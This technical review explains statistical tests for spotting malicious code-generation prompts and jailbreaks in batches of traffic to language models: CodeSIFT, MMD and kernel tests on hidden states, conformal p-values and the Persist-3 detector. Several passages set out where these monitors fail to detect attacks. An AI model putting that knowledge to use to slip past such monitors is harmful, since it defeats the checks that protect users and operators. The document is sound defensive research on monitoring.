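The static-analysis tools gave mixed results. Bandit, a free scanner that needs no access to the model, did almost as well as CodeSIFT on DeepSeek-Coder, with an AUROC of about 0.76 to 1.0, but stayed near chance on the other two models. The DeepSeek-Coder result is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which describes Bandit as largely flat at around 0.5 to 0.6.

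The AUROC of Semgrep and the taint tracker often fell below 0.5, and in several settings it approached zero as the batch and the contaminated fraction grew. The two tools may have flagged benign answers more often because the benign pool includes small web endpoints, the kind of code they inspect most closely.

The tools that Quinzan and colleagues describe as confidently wrong do separate clean batches from contaminated ones, because an AUROC near zero separates them as well as an AUROC near one, only in the opposite direction. A two-sided test on the same marks could have flagged many of these batches without any knowledge of the attack, with slightly less power than a one-sided test in the right direction. It would also fit the stated aim of detecting any departure from normal behaviour. So CodeSIFT's advantage over the scanners depends partly on the choice of a one-sided test. The two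 pools also differ systematically in something as crude as the number of scanner warnings, which makes it more likely that other simple features would separate them too.

### Power at the 1% level

CodeSIFT's decision rule uses a 1% significance level, but the text reports AUROC and the false positive rate, not the share of contaminated batches that the rule flags (its power). The AUROC doesn't determine the power, but we can estimate it roughly if we assume that the test statistic is normally distributed with the same spread on clean and contaminated batches, and that the threshold flags exactly 1% of clean batches. The power is then as follows.

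| AUROC | Power at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.85 | 19% |
| 0.88 | 25% |
| 0.98 | 72% |

On these assumptions, CodeSIFT would catch at most one in five contaminated batches at the lowest contaminated fraction on AuthSec. On InfraCloud, even at the peak, it would catch about a quarter of them with the worst model and nearly three quarters with the best. The true figures could be higher or lower, because contaminated batches may have more variable statistics than clean ones. A near-perfect AUROC usually means good detection at the 1% level too, so the AuthSec results at 40% to 50% contamination are probably strong on both measures, although an attacker who can choose the mixture has little reason to make half of the batch malicious.

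### The source of the clean batches

Quinzan and colleagues tested CodeSIFT at significance levels from 1% to 9% and found that its false positive rate stayed close to the chosen level for all three models in both domains. They don't say where the clean batches came from, but they describe only one benign pool, so the clean batches and the reference sample probably both came from it.

If so, the result is weak evidence about CodeSIFT itself. Two random parts of one pool are exchangeable, so a sound test would keep its false positive rate even if the score were a random number. The accurate rates would mainly confirm that Welch's approximation works at these sample sizes. They also suggest that the clean batches didn't overlap much with the reference sample. If each batch were a random quarter of the pool and the reference sample were the whole pool, the two would be more alike than the test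 assumes, and a test at the 1% level would flag only about 0.1% of clean batches.

Unfamiliar benign prompts would then remain untested. The benign records are all Python skeletons with a gap to fill, written by the same people. Programmers also ask for help in other languages, paste in error messages and want explanations of existing code. If the model's answers to such requests got higher influence scores for innocent reasons, CodeSIFT would raise false alarms. A more informative experiment would keep the reference sample and test batches of benign prompts from other people, ideally real users.

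The malicious pool has a similar problem. For each malicious record, the researchers wrote the skeleton first and then an instruction aimed at a chosen weakness. Someone writing prompts for two different purposes can easily make one set longer or more complicated without noticing. The researchers also didn't test CodeSIFT on malicious prompts written by anyone else, so it is unclear how much of its performance depends on how they wrote their own.

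### Simpler explanations and cheaper scores

Small differences between the pools could explain a high AUROC, because averaging over a batch magnifies them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports that, across 444 programming tasks, prompt length alone predicted whether a model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.657. Suppose some irrelevant feature separated individual malicious prompts from benign ones equally well. If the feature were normally distributed with equal variance in both pools, and the reference sample were large, batches in which half the prompts were malicious would have an AUROC of about 0.98 with 100 prompts per batch and about 0.86 with 30.

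Di Cicco tested whether a predictor trained on the model's hidden states, the vectors of activations the model computes for a prompt, relied on prompt length. He removed the part of each hidden-state dimension that a linear function of prompt length could predict, then retrained the predictor. Its AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of the signal came from something other than length. One could check CodeSIFT in a similar way by fitting the relation between influence score and answer length on benign prompts, subtracting the predicted score from every prompt's actual score, and running the test on what remains.

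The length of an answer can affect scores based on gradients. *LESS* (2024), which introduces a method for choosing training examples by their gradients, found that gradient size fell strongly as answers got longer. That method averages the gradients of the tokens, whereas CodeSIFT adds them up, so CodeSIFT's scores probably rise with length.

Comparing CodeSIFT with simpler scores that Quinzan and colleagues left out, such as the plain gradient norm or the model's average loss on its own answers, would also show whether the influence calculation is worth the extra computation. The gradient norm requires no estimate of the curvature, and the loss requires no gradients. If either did as well as CodeSIFT, operators could skip the most complicated part of the method.

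Hidden states are another alternative that takes little extra compute, because a model already produces them when it reads a prompt. Sternfeld and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them to predict, before the model had written any code, whether its answer would be both functional and secure. The average AUROC was 0.753 for weaknesses caused by missing input checks and 0.674 for those caused by one local choice, such as a weak algorithm. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that similar classifiers could detect vulnerable code that was already written and worked better on larger models.

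These figures are for single prompts or pieces of code, so they can't be compared with CodeSIFT's batch AUROC. The classifiers also had the advantage of training on examples labelled by outcome. Sternfeld and colleagues trained and tested theirs on slight variations of the same prompts, which is easier than recognising a new attack. A fair comparison would apply a two-sample test to the hidden states with only benign prompts as a reference, which Quinzan and colleagues did not do.

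### Acting on an alarm

When CodeSIFT flags a batch, the operator still has to find the malicious prompts. Blocking the whole batch would also block its benign users, who would usually be the majority in practice. The operator could divide the batch by account and test each part. With five accounts, each test would need a significance level of 0.2% to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, and would have only a fifth of the prompts on average. CodeSIFT does worst on small batches, so dividing the batch would work best if a single account had sent most of the malicious prompts.

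## Kernel tests on a model's hidden states

CodeSIFT reduces each prompt to one number and compares two averages, so it can miss any change that doesn't affect the average. A kernel test compares whole distributions and works on both single numbers and vectors. An operator can therefore apply it directly to a language model's hidden states without designing a score. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, the hidden state for one token at one layer typically has about 4,000 entries.

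These tests usually use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as their statistic. Researchers first tried MMD on attacks against image classifiers. It seemed to work, then seemed to fail, then worked again when they applied it to a network's internal features instead of pixels. A 2026 test for jailbreaks applies a related idea to a language model's hidden states.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two points. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

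k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

Let X and X′ be independent draws from the reference distribution P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from the batch distribution Q. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference, plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if P and Q are equal.

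*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent definition that explains the name. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among all functions that the kernel can build within a limit on their size. In effect, the test uses the behaviour score that best separates the two sets, so nobody has to choose a score in advance.

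With n reference points and m batch points, the unbiased estimator of MMD² is

1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m − 1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out pairs with i = j. A point's similarity to itself is always 1, so including those pairs would inflate the estimate. Because the estimator is right on average, it must sometimes be negative when the true value is zero.

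Suppose three reference prompts have scores 0, 2 and 4, and the batch is three copies of one prompt with score 2. Both averages are 2, so a test that compares averages cannot detect a difference. With σ = 1, points 2 apart have similarity 0.135 and points 4 apart have similarity 0.0003.

- Within the reference, the average similarity is (0.135 + 0.135 + 0.0003)/3 = 0.090.
- Within the batch, it is 1.
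- Between the sets, it is (0.135 + 1 + 0.135)/3 = 0.424.

The estimate is 0.090 + 1 − 2 × 0.424 = 0.24. To judge whether that is large, the operator can reshuffle the labels as before. Eight of the 20 ways to split these six points into two sets of three give a value at least this high, so p = 0.4. Three prompts are far too few to raise an alarm, but the statistic does respond to a batch of near-copies, and the p-value would fall with more of them.

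### What the bandwidth decides

With σ = 10 in the same example, every similarity lies between 0.92 and 1, and the estimate falls to −0.012. The copies no longer stand out. For a very wide kernel, k(x, y) is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ², and substituting this into the definition gives

MMD² ≈ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² / σ²,

where μ_P and μ_Q are the two averages. A wide Gaussian kernel therefore turns MMD into a test on averages, with the blind spot that MMD was supposed to remove. A very narrow kernel fails in another way. If σ is much smaller than the distance between any two points, all the similarities are close to zero and so is the estimate, whatever the two sets look like.

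A common default is to set σ to the median distance between points. This avoids both extremes but weights every entry of a vector equally, which weakens the test when there are thousands of entries. Suppose a hidden state has 4,000 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1, and the batch average shifts by 0.5 in one of them. With 100 prompts in each set, that shift is 3.5 standard errors, large enough for a test on that entry alone to detect. A wide kernel effectively sums the squared gaps in all 4,000 entries. The shift adds 0.25 to this sum, but chance alone moves it by about 1.8, so the test would almost certainly miss the shift. The entries of real hidden states are correlated, so the figures would differ, but the problem remains. Much of the later work on kernel tests is about finding the few directions that matter.

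### Energy distance and classifier tests

Energy distance avoids the choice of bandwidth by using plain distances:

D²(P, Q) = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

This is the MMD formula with minus the distance in place of the kernel. Like MMD with a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The two statistics often agree. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) lists both for five sets of images compared with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and they rank the five sets in the same order. The energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, but it can be less sensitive than MMD. On the six points above, it is the same for all 20 splits, so a permutation test would give p = 1. With a larger sample, the test would detect the difference, but less readily than MMD with a well-chosen Gaussian kernel.

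A classifier two-sample test takes a more direct route:

1. Label the reference prompts 0 and the batch prompts 1, and set aside half of each.
2. Train a classifier on the other half to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the prompts set aside.

If the batch is no different from the reference, the labels carry no information and the accuracy should be close to 50%. With 50 held-out prompts from each set, about 63 correct answers out of 100 are enough to reject the hypothesis of no difference at the 1% level.

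This test is also a form of MMD. Its kernel k measures the similarity of two prompts as 1 if the classifier assigns both to the batch, and 0 otherwise. MMD is then the difference between the two sets in the share of prompts that the classifier assigns to the batch. For sets of equal size, that is twice the accuracy minus 1. The classifier is a learned kernel, and training it uses half the data.

The held-out half is essential because a linear classifier on hidden states with 4,000 entries can almost always separate 200 prompts perfectly, however they are labelled. Its accuracy on the training data would therefore be 100% even for a clean batch. The alternative is to use all the data and retrain the classifier for every reshuffle of the labels, which takes much more computing.

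*Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, a guide for practitioners, recommends this method for finding out whether data have drifted, and gives an AUROC of 0.60 as an example of sufficient evidence. The false positive rate of a fixed cut-off like that depends on the sample size. A clean batch would exceed it about 14% of the time with 20 held-out prompts in each set, and less than 0.1% of the time with 200. The guide also warns that a negative result doesn't prove there is no drift, because another model or other features might have found it. That applies to every test here. The guide recommends starting with a simple, interpretable classifier, which helps with monitoring because the features the classifier relies on show the operator where to look.

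### The dispute over adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Kathrin Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed detecting such inputs in batches. (This is not the Grosse whose work on influence functions came up earlier.) They argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because the classifier would otherwise handle them correctly.

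The experiments used MMD with a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, at the 5% level. The data were handwritten digits, features of Android apps, and medical measurements. An attack counted as "confidently detected" at a given batch size if the test rejected in all 200 repetitions. In most cases 50 adversarial inputs were enough, and in some 10 were. One attack on the digits needed 100, and another, which changed about one pixel per image, escaped detection even in batches of 500. The test accepted about 95% of benign samples, as expected at the 5% level.

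Comparing inputs within one class at a time sometimes helped. For one attack on the Android data, it reduced the number of inputs needed to detect the attack from 50 to 10. Harmless variation is smaller within a class, so an attack stands out more. An operator could try the same with prompts, for example by comparing coding requests only with other coding requests.

For the digit images, the size of the MMD did not indicate whether the images had been attacked. The MMD between unaltered samples was 0.105, and the strongest attack in the comparison raised it to 0.603. Blurring the images, which is not an attack, raised it to 1.021, and mirroring them raised it to 0.306, more than some of the attacks did.

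Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tested ten detection methods against a stronger attack. Although the attack was not designed to evade the MMD test, the test failed to reject the null hypothesis with 100 digit images, and with CIFAR-10 colour photographs it failed even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification".

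A failure to reject means only that the test did not detect a difference between two distributions, which may still differ. Gao and colleagues reproduced this failure to reject on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to three causes. The Gaussian kernel on pixels measured similarity between images poorly, nobody had tuned its bandwidth for power, and adversarial images may depend on one another, for instance if an attacker makes several from one original.

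They dealt with the first cause by moving the test from pixels to what they call semantic features, the activations in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. Two photographs of different cats can have very different pixels and similar activations, while an adversarial image has nearly the pixels of its original and very different activations. Their kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) s(x, y) + ε] · q(x, y),

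where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw images, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The features do most of the work. The factor q and the constant ε ensure that the MMD is still zero only if the two distributions are equal, even if the classifier maps different images to the same features.

To address the second cause, they chose ε and the two bandwidths by maximising the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation. This ratio determines the test's power in large samples, so it is a better target than the MMD alone, since a bandwidth that raises the MMD might also raise the noise. They trained the kernel on 500 images from each set and tested it on other images. The method needs no labels or knowledge of the attack, but an operator who uses it has to set aside part of the batch for training.

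To address the third cause, they replaced reshuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each point's contribution to the statistic by random numbers. These numbers are similar for neighbouring points, so the simulated values keep some of the dependence in the data. In a monitor, dependence among benign prompts, such as one user's retries, could cause false alarms. Dependence among attack prompts is less of a concern because rejecting the null hypothesis is correct when attacks are present.

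The new test had higher power than six existing two-sample tests, including a classifier test, against six attacks with 500 images per set. Its false positive rate at the 5% level was 5.3% on photographs of house numbers and 4.9% on a larger image collection. In a separate comparison, Gao and colleagues also applied the wild bootstrap to tests with other kernels, and the test with semantic features still did better. The test also worked with features from a different network than the one under attack. If this is also true of language models, an operator without access to a model's internals could use features from an open-weight model instead.

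Gao and colleagues also tried two kinds of features that earlier work had designed for detecting single adversarial images. Tests on these features had false positive rates far above 5%, more likely because the calculation treated the two sets differently at some point, for instance by fitting the features to one of them. Gao and colleagues blame the features' sensitivity to any perturbation, which is doubtful because two exchangeable sets remain exchangeable if an operator computes a feature in the same way for both, however sensitive the feature is. Tests on hidden states could also produce too many false positives if an operator standardises the states with averages from the reference sample alone and then reshuffles the labels without repeating that step.

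### Changes in spread

MMD on semantic features still loses power when batches are small. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured its power at 91% with 100 adversarial images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They attribute much of this weakness to MMD responding mainly to shifts in the centre of the features. Adversarial images often lie close to the boundary between two classes, which can change how widely their features spread without moving the centre much.

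MMD with a suitable bandwidth can detect a change in spread, as the example with three copies showed, so this is a matter of degree. But a statistic aimed at spread needs fewer points. One of the two that Zhou and colleagues propose compares the quantity

V = E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′)

in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, V is 1 minus the average similarity between points in the same set. In the example it is 0.91 for the reference and 0 for the three copies. Their second statistic adds small random noise to each image and compares how the features respond, because images near a boundary should be less stable. They combine the two and set the threshold by reshuffling.

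At one common attack strength, the combination had a power of nearly 1 with 10 images, at least 24.8% better than the other tests in the comparison. It also outperformed them when only a fifth of the images in a batch were adversarial. Zhou and colleagues point out that a benign change in the same properties may also trigger the test.

These statistics may not all carry over to prompts. The statistic for spread should, since prompts from one template are probably less varied than ordinary traffic. The noise statistic is less certain to, because it depends on adversarial images being natural images altered just enough to cross a decision boundary, and a malicious prompt written from scratch is not an alteration of a benign one.

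### A hidden-state test for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what its safety training should prevent. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a two-sample test to a model's hidden states to find jailbreaks among benign traffic. The test requires only an attack-free reference. It is adaptive, meaning it learns its statistic from the data, and it returns an anomaly score and the features that locate the attack signal in activation space. According to the abstract, it detected attacks in the llama3-jailbreaks dataset significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The abstract doesn't give the power, batch size, contaminated fraction or calibration method, so the test's performance can't be compared with CodeSIFT's.

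The abstract also doesn't specify the learned statistic. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) describes SPARKER, a method with the same ingredients that shows how such a test can work. SPARKER compares a sample that may contain anomalies with an anomaly-free reference. It places a small number of Gaussian kernels in the vector space and trains them to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a kind of point is in the sample than in the reference. Training moves the kernels towards regions where the two differ. A handful of kernels could find significant anomalies in spaces with thousands of dimensions, in problems including intrusion detection and checking the output of generative models.

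Local kernels suit rare anomalies because ordinary MMD averages over all pairs of points, so it shrinks in proportion to the contaminated fraction. Suppose 5 of 100 prompts in a batch fall in a small region that contains only 0.1% of benign traffic. A benign batch of that size would have 0.1 prompts there on average, and the probability of five or more is below one in ten million. The evidence is weaker if the operator found the region by searching, but even across 10,000 separate regions, the probability that any would show such an excess by chance is below 0.1%. The operator can also inspect the prompts near the kernel's position.

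Local kernels would help little if the attack prompts were scattered, because no region would then hold enough of them.

The abstract also reports that the jailbreaks fall into two nearly orthogonal groups, scaffolded prompts and direct ones. Scaffolded prompts presumably wrap the request in a longer text, such as a story or a set of rules. The abstract presents the two groups as evidence against the view that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses. If this is right, a monitor that checks only one direction could miss a whole group of attacks.

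Angles between directions are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within three degrees of a right angle, and even two estimates of the same thing can be far apart, as *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) shows for prompts to robots. The study trained one probe, a simple classifier on hidden states, to recognise textual jailbreaks and another to recognise requests that are harmless as text but dangerous as physical actions. The angle between the two probes was 76°. Splitting the same unsafe prompts at random and training a probe on each part still gave an average angle of 60°. These random angles varied by only about 1.6°, so the two kinds of prompt did differ by more than chance, but most of the 76° came from noise in training. The angle also depended on the method. For the same model, the directions from the average safe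 prompt to the average of each unsafe group were only 49° apart.

According to the workshop abstract, the two groups are "visible in benign data too". Benign prompts can also be long and elaborate or short and direct, so the split may reflect the form of a prompt and have little to do with harm.

### Surface cues

Classifiers that work on hidden states seem to rely heavily on a prompt's form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from benign prompts using the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. For all seven models tested, probes trained with one collection of forbidden questions caught at most 15% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another collection. A method that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well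 as the probes on the original datasets, with accuracy above 95% in most cases.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, such as turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes flagged most of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased those versions so that they no longer followed the original pattern, the false alarms largely disappeared. The results for AdvBench were as follows.

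| Model | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | under 1% |

Single words also affected the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of benign questions that contain alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

Hidden states may still contain information about harm despite these results, because a probe uses whatever separates its training data most easily. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared two probes on harmful and benign prompts from the same benchmark, where differences of form should matter less. A probe on a middle layer still separated them with an AUROC of 0.933, but one on an early layer reached only 0.643. Both probes also separated two collections of harmless prompts, with AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.866, so the early-layer probe was better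 at telling harmless collections apart than at detecting harm. The choice of layer also matters for a batch test, and a middle layer looks safer than an early one.

Part of this objection does not apply to a two-sample test. Wang and colleagues' probes failed on new datasets because they had learned cues specific to the malicious prompts in their training data. A two-sample test is not trained on known attacks, so it does not rely on their cues. Surface cues can even raise its power. If an attacker sends hundreds of variations on one template, a test that detects their shared form will flag the batch whether or not hidden states encode harm.

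The objection is more serious for false alarms. Form and topic also vary in benign traffic, and averaging over a batch makes small differences easier to detect. The probe's AUROC between the two harmless collections was 0.792. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the collections' means are 1.15 standard deviations apart. The average score of 20 prompts from one collection would then be about five standard errors from the mean of a large reference sample from the other. A two-sided test at the 1% level would flag more than 99% of such batches, though none contained a harmful prompt. A test on the full hidden states could also detect this difference, as well as others.

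These alarms, like the MMD alarms on harmless changes in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, would not count as statistical errors. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) tries to avoid such alarms by testing a different null hypothesis, that the new sample is not substantively worse than the old one. It compares the two samples by their outlier scores. Applied to hidden states, the test would check whether the batch contains more outliers than the reference. It would tolerate some harmless variation, but prompts on a new, innocent topic could still look like outliers.

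Hidden states are also an imperfect measure of behaviour. The model computes them while reading the prompt, so they reflect the prompt's wording and subject as well as what the model is about to do. A test on them may flag a batch of prompts that the model would answer just as it answers benign ones. Influence scores and the model's answers also depend on the prompt's content, but less directly.

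The features that the workshop test returns would help reviewers dismiss false alarms faster, but would not reduce the number of false alarms. For example, a reviewer can quickly dismiss an alarm that comes from a kernel surrounded by requests for help with tax forms. This works only if someone can tell what a direction in activation space stands for.

Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests a direct check. An operator could run the test on a batch of jailbreaks, a batch of harmless rewrites with the same structure, and a batch of paraphrases of those rewrites. If the test flags the first two batches equally often but does not flag the third, it is detecting the prompts' structure. The operator could also run the same test on word counts, which requires no access to the model. If word counts worked as well, the hidden states would be adding nothing.

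## Conformal p-values for a stream of prompts

A kernel test compares two sets of prompts. A monitor can instead score each prompt as it arrives, convert the score into a p-value, and pool the p-values from a batch or from the latest few prompts. Conformal p-values suit this because they depend only on the new score's rank among held-out reference scores, so they work with any behaviour score and put scores with different units on one scale.

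### From a score to a p-value

The operator splits the reference sample into two parts. One part goes into building the score, for example by estimating the average hidden state of a benign prompt. The other part, the calibration set, plays no role in building it. If the calibration set has n prompts and a high score means an unusual prompt, a new prompt gets

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

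Suppose there are 99 calibration scores, and 4 of them are at least as high as the new prompt's score. Then p = 5/100 = 0.05. If none is as high, p = 0.01, which is the lowest value any prompt can get with 99 calibration scores.

This is a permutation test with a batch of one. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so p is at most 0.05 with probability 5%. The split is necessary because prompts used to build the score tend to look more typical than new benign prompts, so calibrating on them would make the new prompts' p-values too small.

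The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. With 99 calibration scores, about one set in seven would give more than 2% of new benign prompts the minimum p-value of 0.01. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that even with 1,600 calibration scores, a threshold of 1% may well flag more than 1.5% of ordinary cases.

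### Pooling the p-values of a batch

Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values. For a batch of m prompts, the statistic is

T = −2 (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_m),

where log is the natural logarithm. If the p-values are independent and uniform, T follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For example, three prompts with p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give T = 13.8 and a pooled p-value of 0.032, lower than any of the three alone.

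Fisher's test suits a batch in which many prompts are somewhat unusual. Simes' method, which multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by m/i and takes the smallest result, responds more to a few extreme prompts. It is less able to detect them with conformal p-values, because these have a minimum. With 99 calibration scores the minimum is 0.01, so a single extreme prompt in a batch of 100 contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is no evidence. Bates and colleagues simulated batches of ten in which half the points of each contaminated batch were outliers, and corrected for testing 100 batches at once. Fisher's test detected nearly all the contaminated batches, while Simes' method detected none.

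Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control*, take one quantile of the batch's scores, such as the median, instead of pooling. They then compute the exact probability that it would rank at least that high among the calibration scores if the two distributions were equal. For a batch of one, the result is the ordinary conformal p-value. If the median of a batch of three is higher than all 99 calibration scores, p is about 0.0006, far below the minimum of 0.01 for a single prompt. The operator has to choose the quantile in advance. The median barely moves if a tenth of the batch is contaminated, so a high quantile would suit that case better.

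Their method also helps an operator who tests many accounts against one reference sample. The accounts' p-values then depend on one another, but Lee and colleagues prove that a standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, still controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged accounts that are clean. The operator therefore doesn't have to split the sample among the accounts.

### The cost of sharing a calibration set

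Fisher's test assumes independent p-values, but all the prompts in a batch share one calibration set. If that set happens to contain few unusual prompts, every benign prompt in the batch looks more unusual than it should, so the error doesn't average out over the batch.

Bates and colleagues prove that when the prompts are clean, the correlation between any two of the p-values, or between the same function of each, is 1/(n + 2). With 99 calibration scores, that is just under 0.01, but a batch of 300 has 44,850 pairs, and together they make the variance of T about four times that of the chi-square distribution. For large samples, the actual false positive rates are as follows.

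| Batch size divided by calibration set size | Actual rate of a 5% test | Actual rate of a 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 12.2% |

These are again averages over calibration sets. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate above 71.7% for one calibration set in ten.

One repair is to shrink the excess of T over its expected value 2m. If γ is the batch size divided by the calibration set size, the corrected test compares

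2m + (T − 2m) / √(1 + γ)

with the usual chi-square threshold. For a batch of 300 and 100 calibration scores, T then has to reach about 716 to reject at the 5% level, instead of 658.

The correction is exact only in the limit of large samples, but a simulation can replace it. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) shows that if all the scores are exchangeable and none tie, the joint distribution of the p-values depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch. With 99 calibration scores, the p-values are distributed like draws from an urn that starts with 100 balls labelled 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Each prompt's p-value is the label of one drawn ball, which is then put back with another ball of the same label. If the first draw is 0.01, the chance that the next one is also 0.01 rises from 1/100 to 2/101, which is how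 the shared calibration set makes small p-values cluster. An operator can simulate thousands of clean batches this way and count how often T is at least as large as the observed value. This is equivalent to a permutation test that uses only the ranks of the scores, and it works for any way of pooling the p-values.

Neither repair helps an operator who draws an unlucky calibration set and then uses it for months. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the same large-sample formula gives the corrected 5% test a false positive rate above 14% for one calibration set in ten. Bates and colleagues therefore also propose raising every p-value so that it is valid for the particular calibration set in use, with a chosen confidence such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration scores, one version of this adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

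The adjustment can reduce detection slightly or substantially. On batches of ten credit card transactions, it lowered the share of contaminated batches detected from 98.1% to 97.3%, but on batches of mammography records it lowered that share from 59.9% to 33.4%. A larger calibration set is probably the better remedy for most operators, because it reduces the underlying problem and benign prompts are usually easy to collect.

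### How Persist-3 works

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used conformal p-values to monitor streams of jailbreak prompts. They define a source as an attack method applied to a given model. Their detector, Persist-3, tests whether the current prompts come from a source the operator already knows, and raises an alarm if none fits. It processes each prompt as follows.

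1. It takes the model's hidden state on the prompt and projects it to at most 32 dimensions. Principal component analysis chooses these dimensions so that they keep as much as possible of the variation among known attacks.
2. For each known source, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the prompt to the source's average. This distance takes the source's own spread into account. A gap of 2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds 4 to it, while the same gap in an independent direction with a standard deviation of 4 adds only 0.25.
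3. It ranks each distance among the distances of held-out prompts from the same source, which gives one conformal p-value per source.
4. For each source, it averages −log p over the last 10 prompts.
5. It takes the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the source that fits best.
6. It raises an alarm if this minimum reaches a threshold on three consecutive prompts.

−log p measures the evidence against a source. It averages about 1 for prompts that come from the source, and it is 3.0 when p = 0.05. With 99 calibration scores it can't exceed 4.6. In tests on short streams the threshold was 2.386. Ten prompts with p-values of about 0.09 each would reach it.

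The average in step 4 is Fisher's T divided by 20. Qian and colleagues set the threshold to the lowest value that keeps alarms below preset limits on validation streams from known sources. Unlike a threshold from the chi-square distribution, this doesn't require the p-values to be independent, which they aren't when they share a calibration set. However, the false alarm rate then depends on how well the validation streams represent later traffic.

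Taking the minimum prevents an alarm when the prompts differ from one known source but match another. Suppose there are two known sources, A and B, and a stream from A has an average of 1 against A and 4 against B. Its minimum is 1. A new attack with averages of 3 and 4 has a minimum of 3, which is above the threshold.

The minimum can still rise when an attacker switches from A to B. When the window holds five prompts from each, both averages are 2.5, so the minimum crosses the threshold even though every prompt matches a known source. One prompt earlier or later, the split is six to four and the minimum is 2.2, which is below the threshold. An alarm requires three consecutive crossings, so this single crossing doesn't trigger one. If the evidence against the wrong source were 4.6 instead of 4, the minimum would cross the threshold in three consecutive windows and trigger a false alarm.

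Qian and colleagues saw such alarms in one set of 10,640 streams that switched between known sources. In 507 of these streams, the first alarm came after the switch, always within 11 prompts. From the twelfth prompt after the switch, the three windows contain nothing from the old source.

### Replacing the known attacks with benign prompts

Most batch tests check whether prompts differ from benign traffic, whereas Persist-3 checks whether attacks differ from known attacks. A stream of prompts using a familiar jailbreak should therefore raise no alarm, but ordinary requests might well raise one, because they need not resemble any known attack. Persist-3 in this form needs another method to pick out the attack prompts first, and its false alarm rates do not apply to benign users, as Qian and colleagues state.

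An operator could use the same calculation with a benign reference in place of the known attacks. An alarm would then mean a departure from normal traffic, and the test would need no examples of attacks. With a single benign reference, step 5 would be unnecessary. But benign prompts are more varied than the output of one attack method, so a single average and spread would describe them poorly, and some attacks could lie well within that spread.

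Several benign references, say for coding, translation and essays, would describe the traffic better. But Persist-3 averages over the window before taking the minimum across references, so a single reference has to fit the whole window, and ordinary users change subject from one prompt to the next. A window with five coding prompts and five translations could look unlike anything the operator has seen before. The operator could avoid this by taking the best-fitting reference for each prompt before averaging. That order lowered detection from 45.2% to 40.0% on Qian and colleagues' attack streams, but it may be better for mixed benign traffic.

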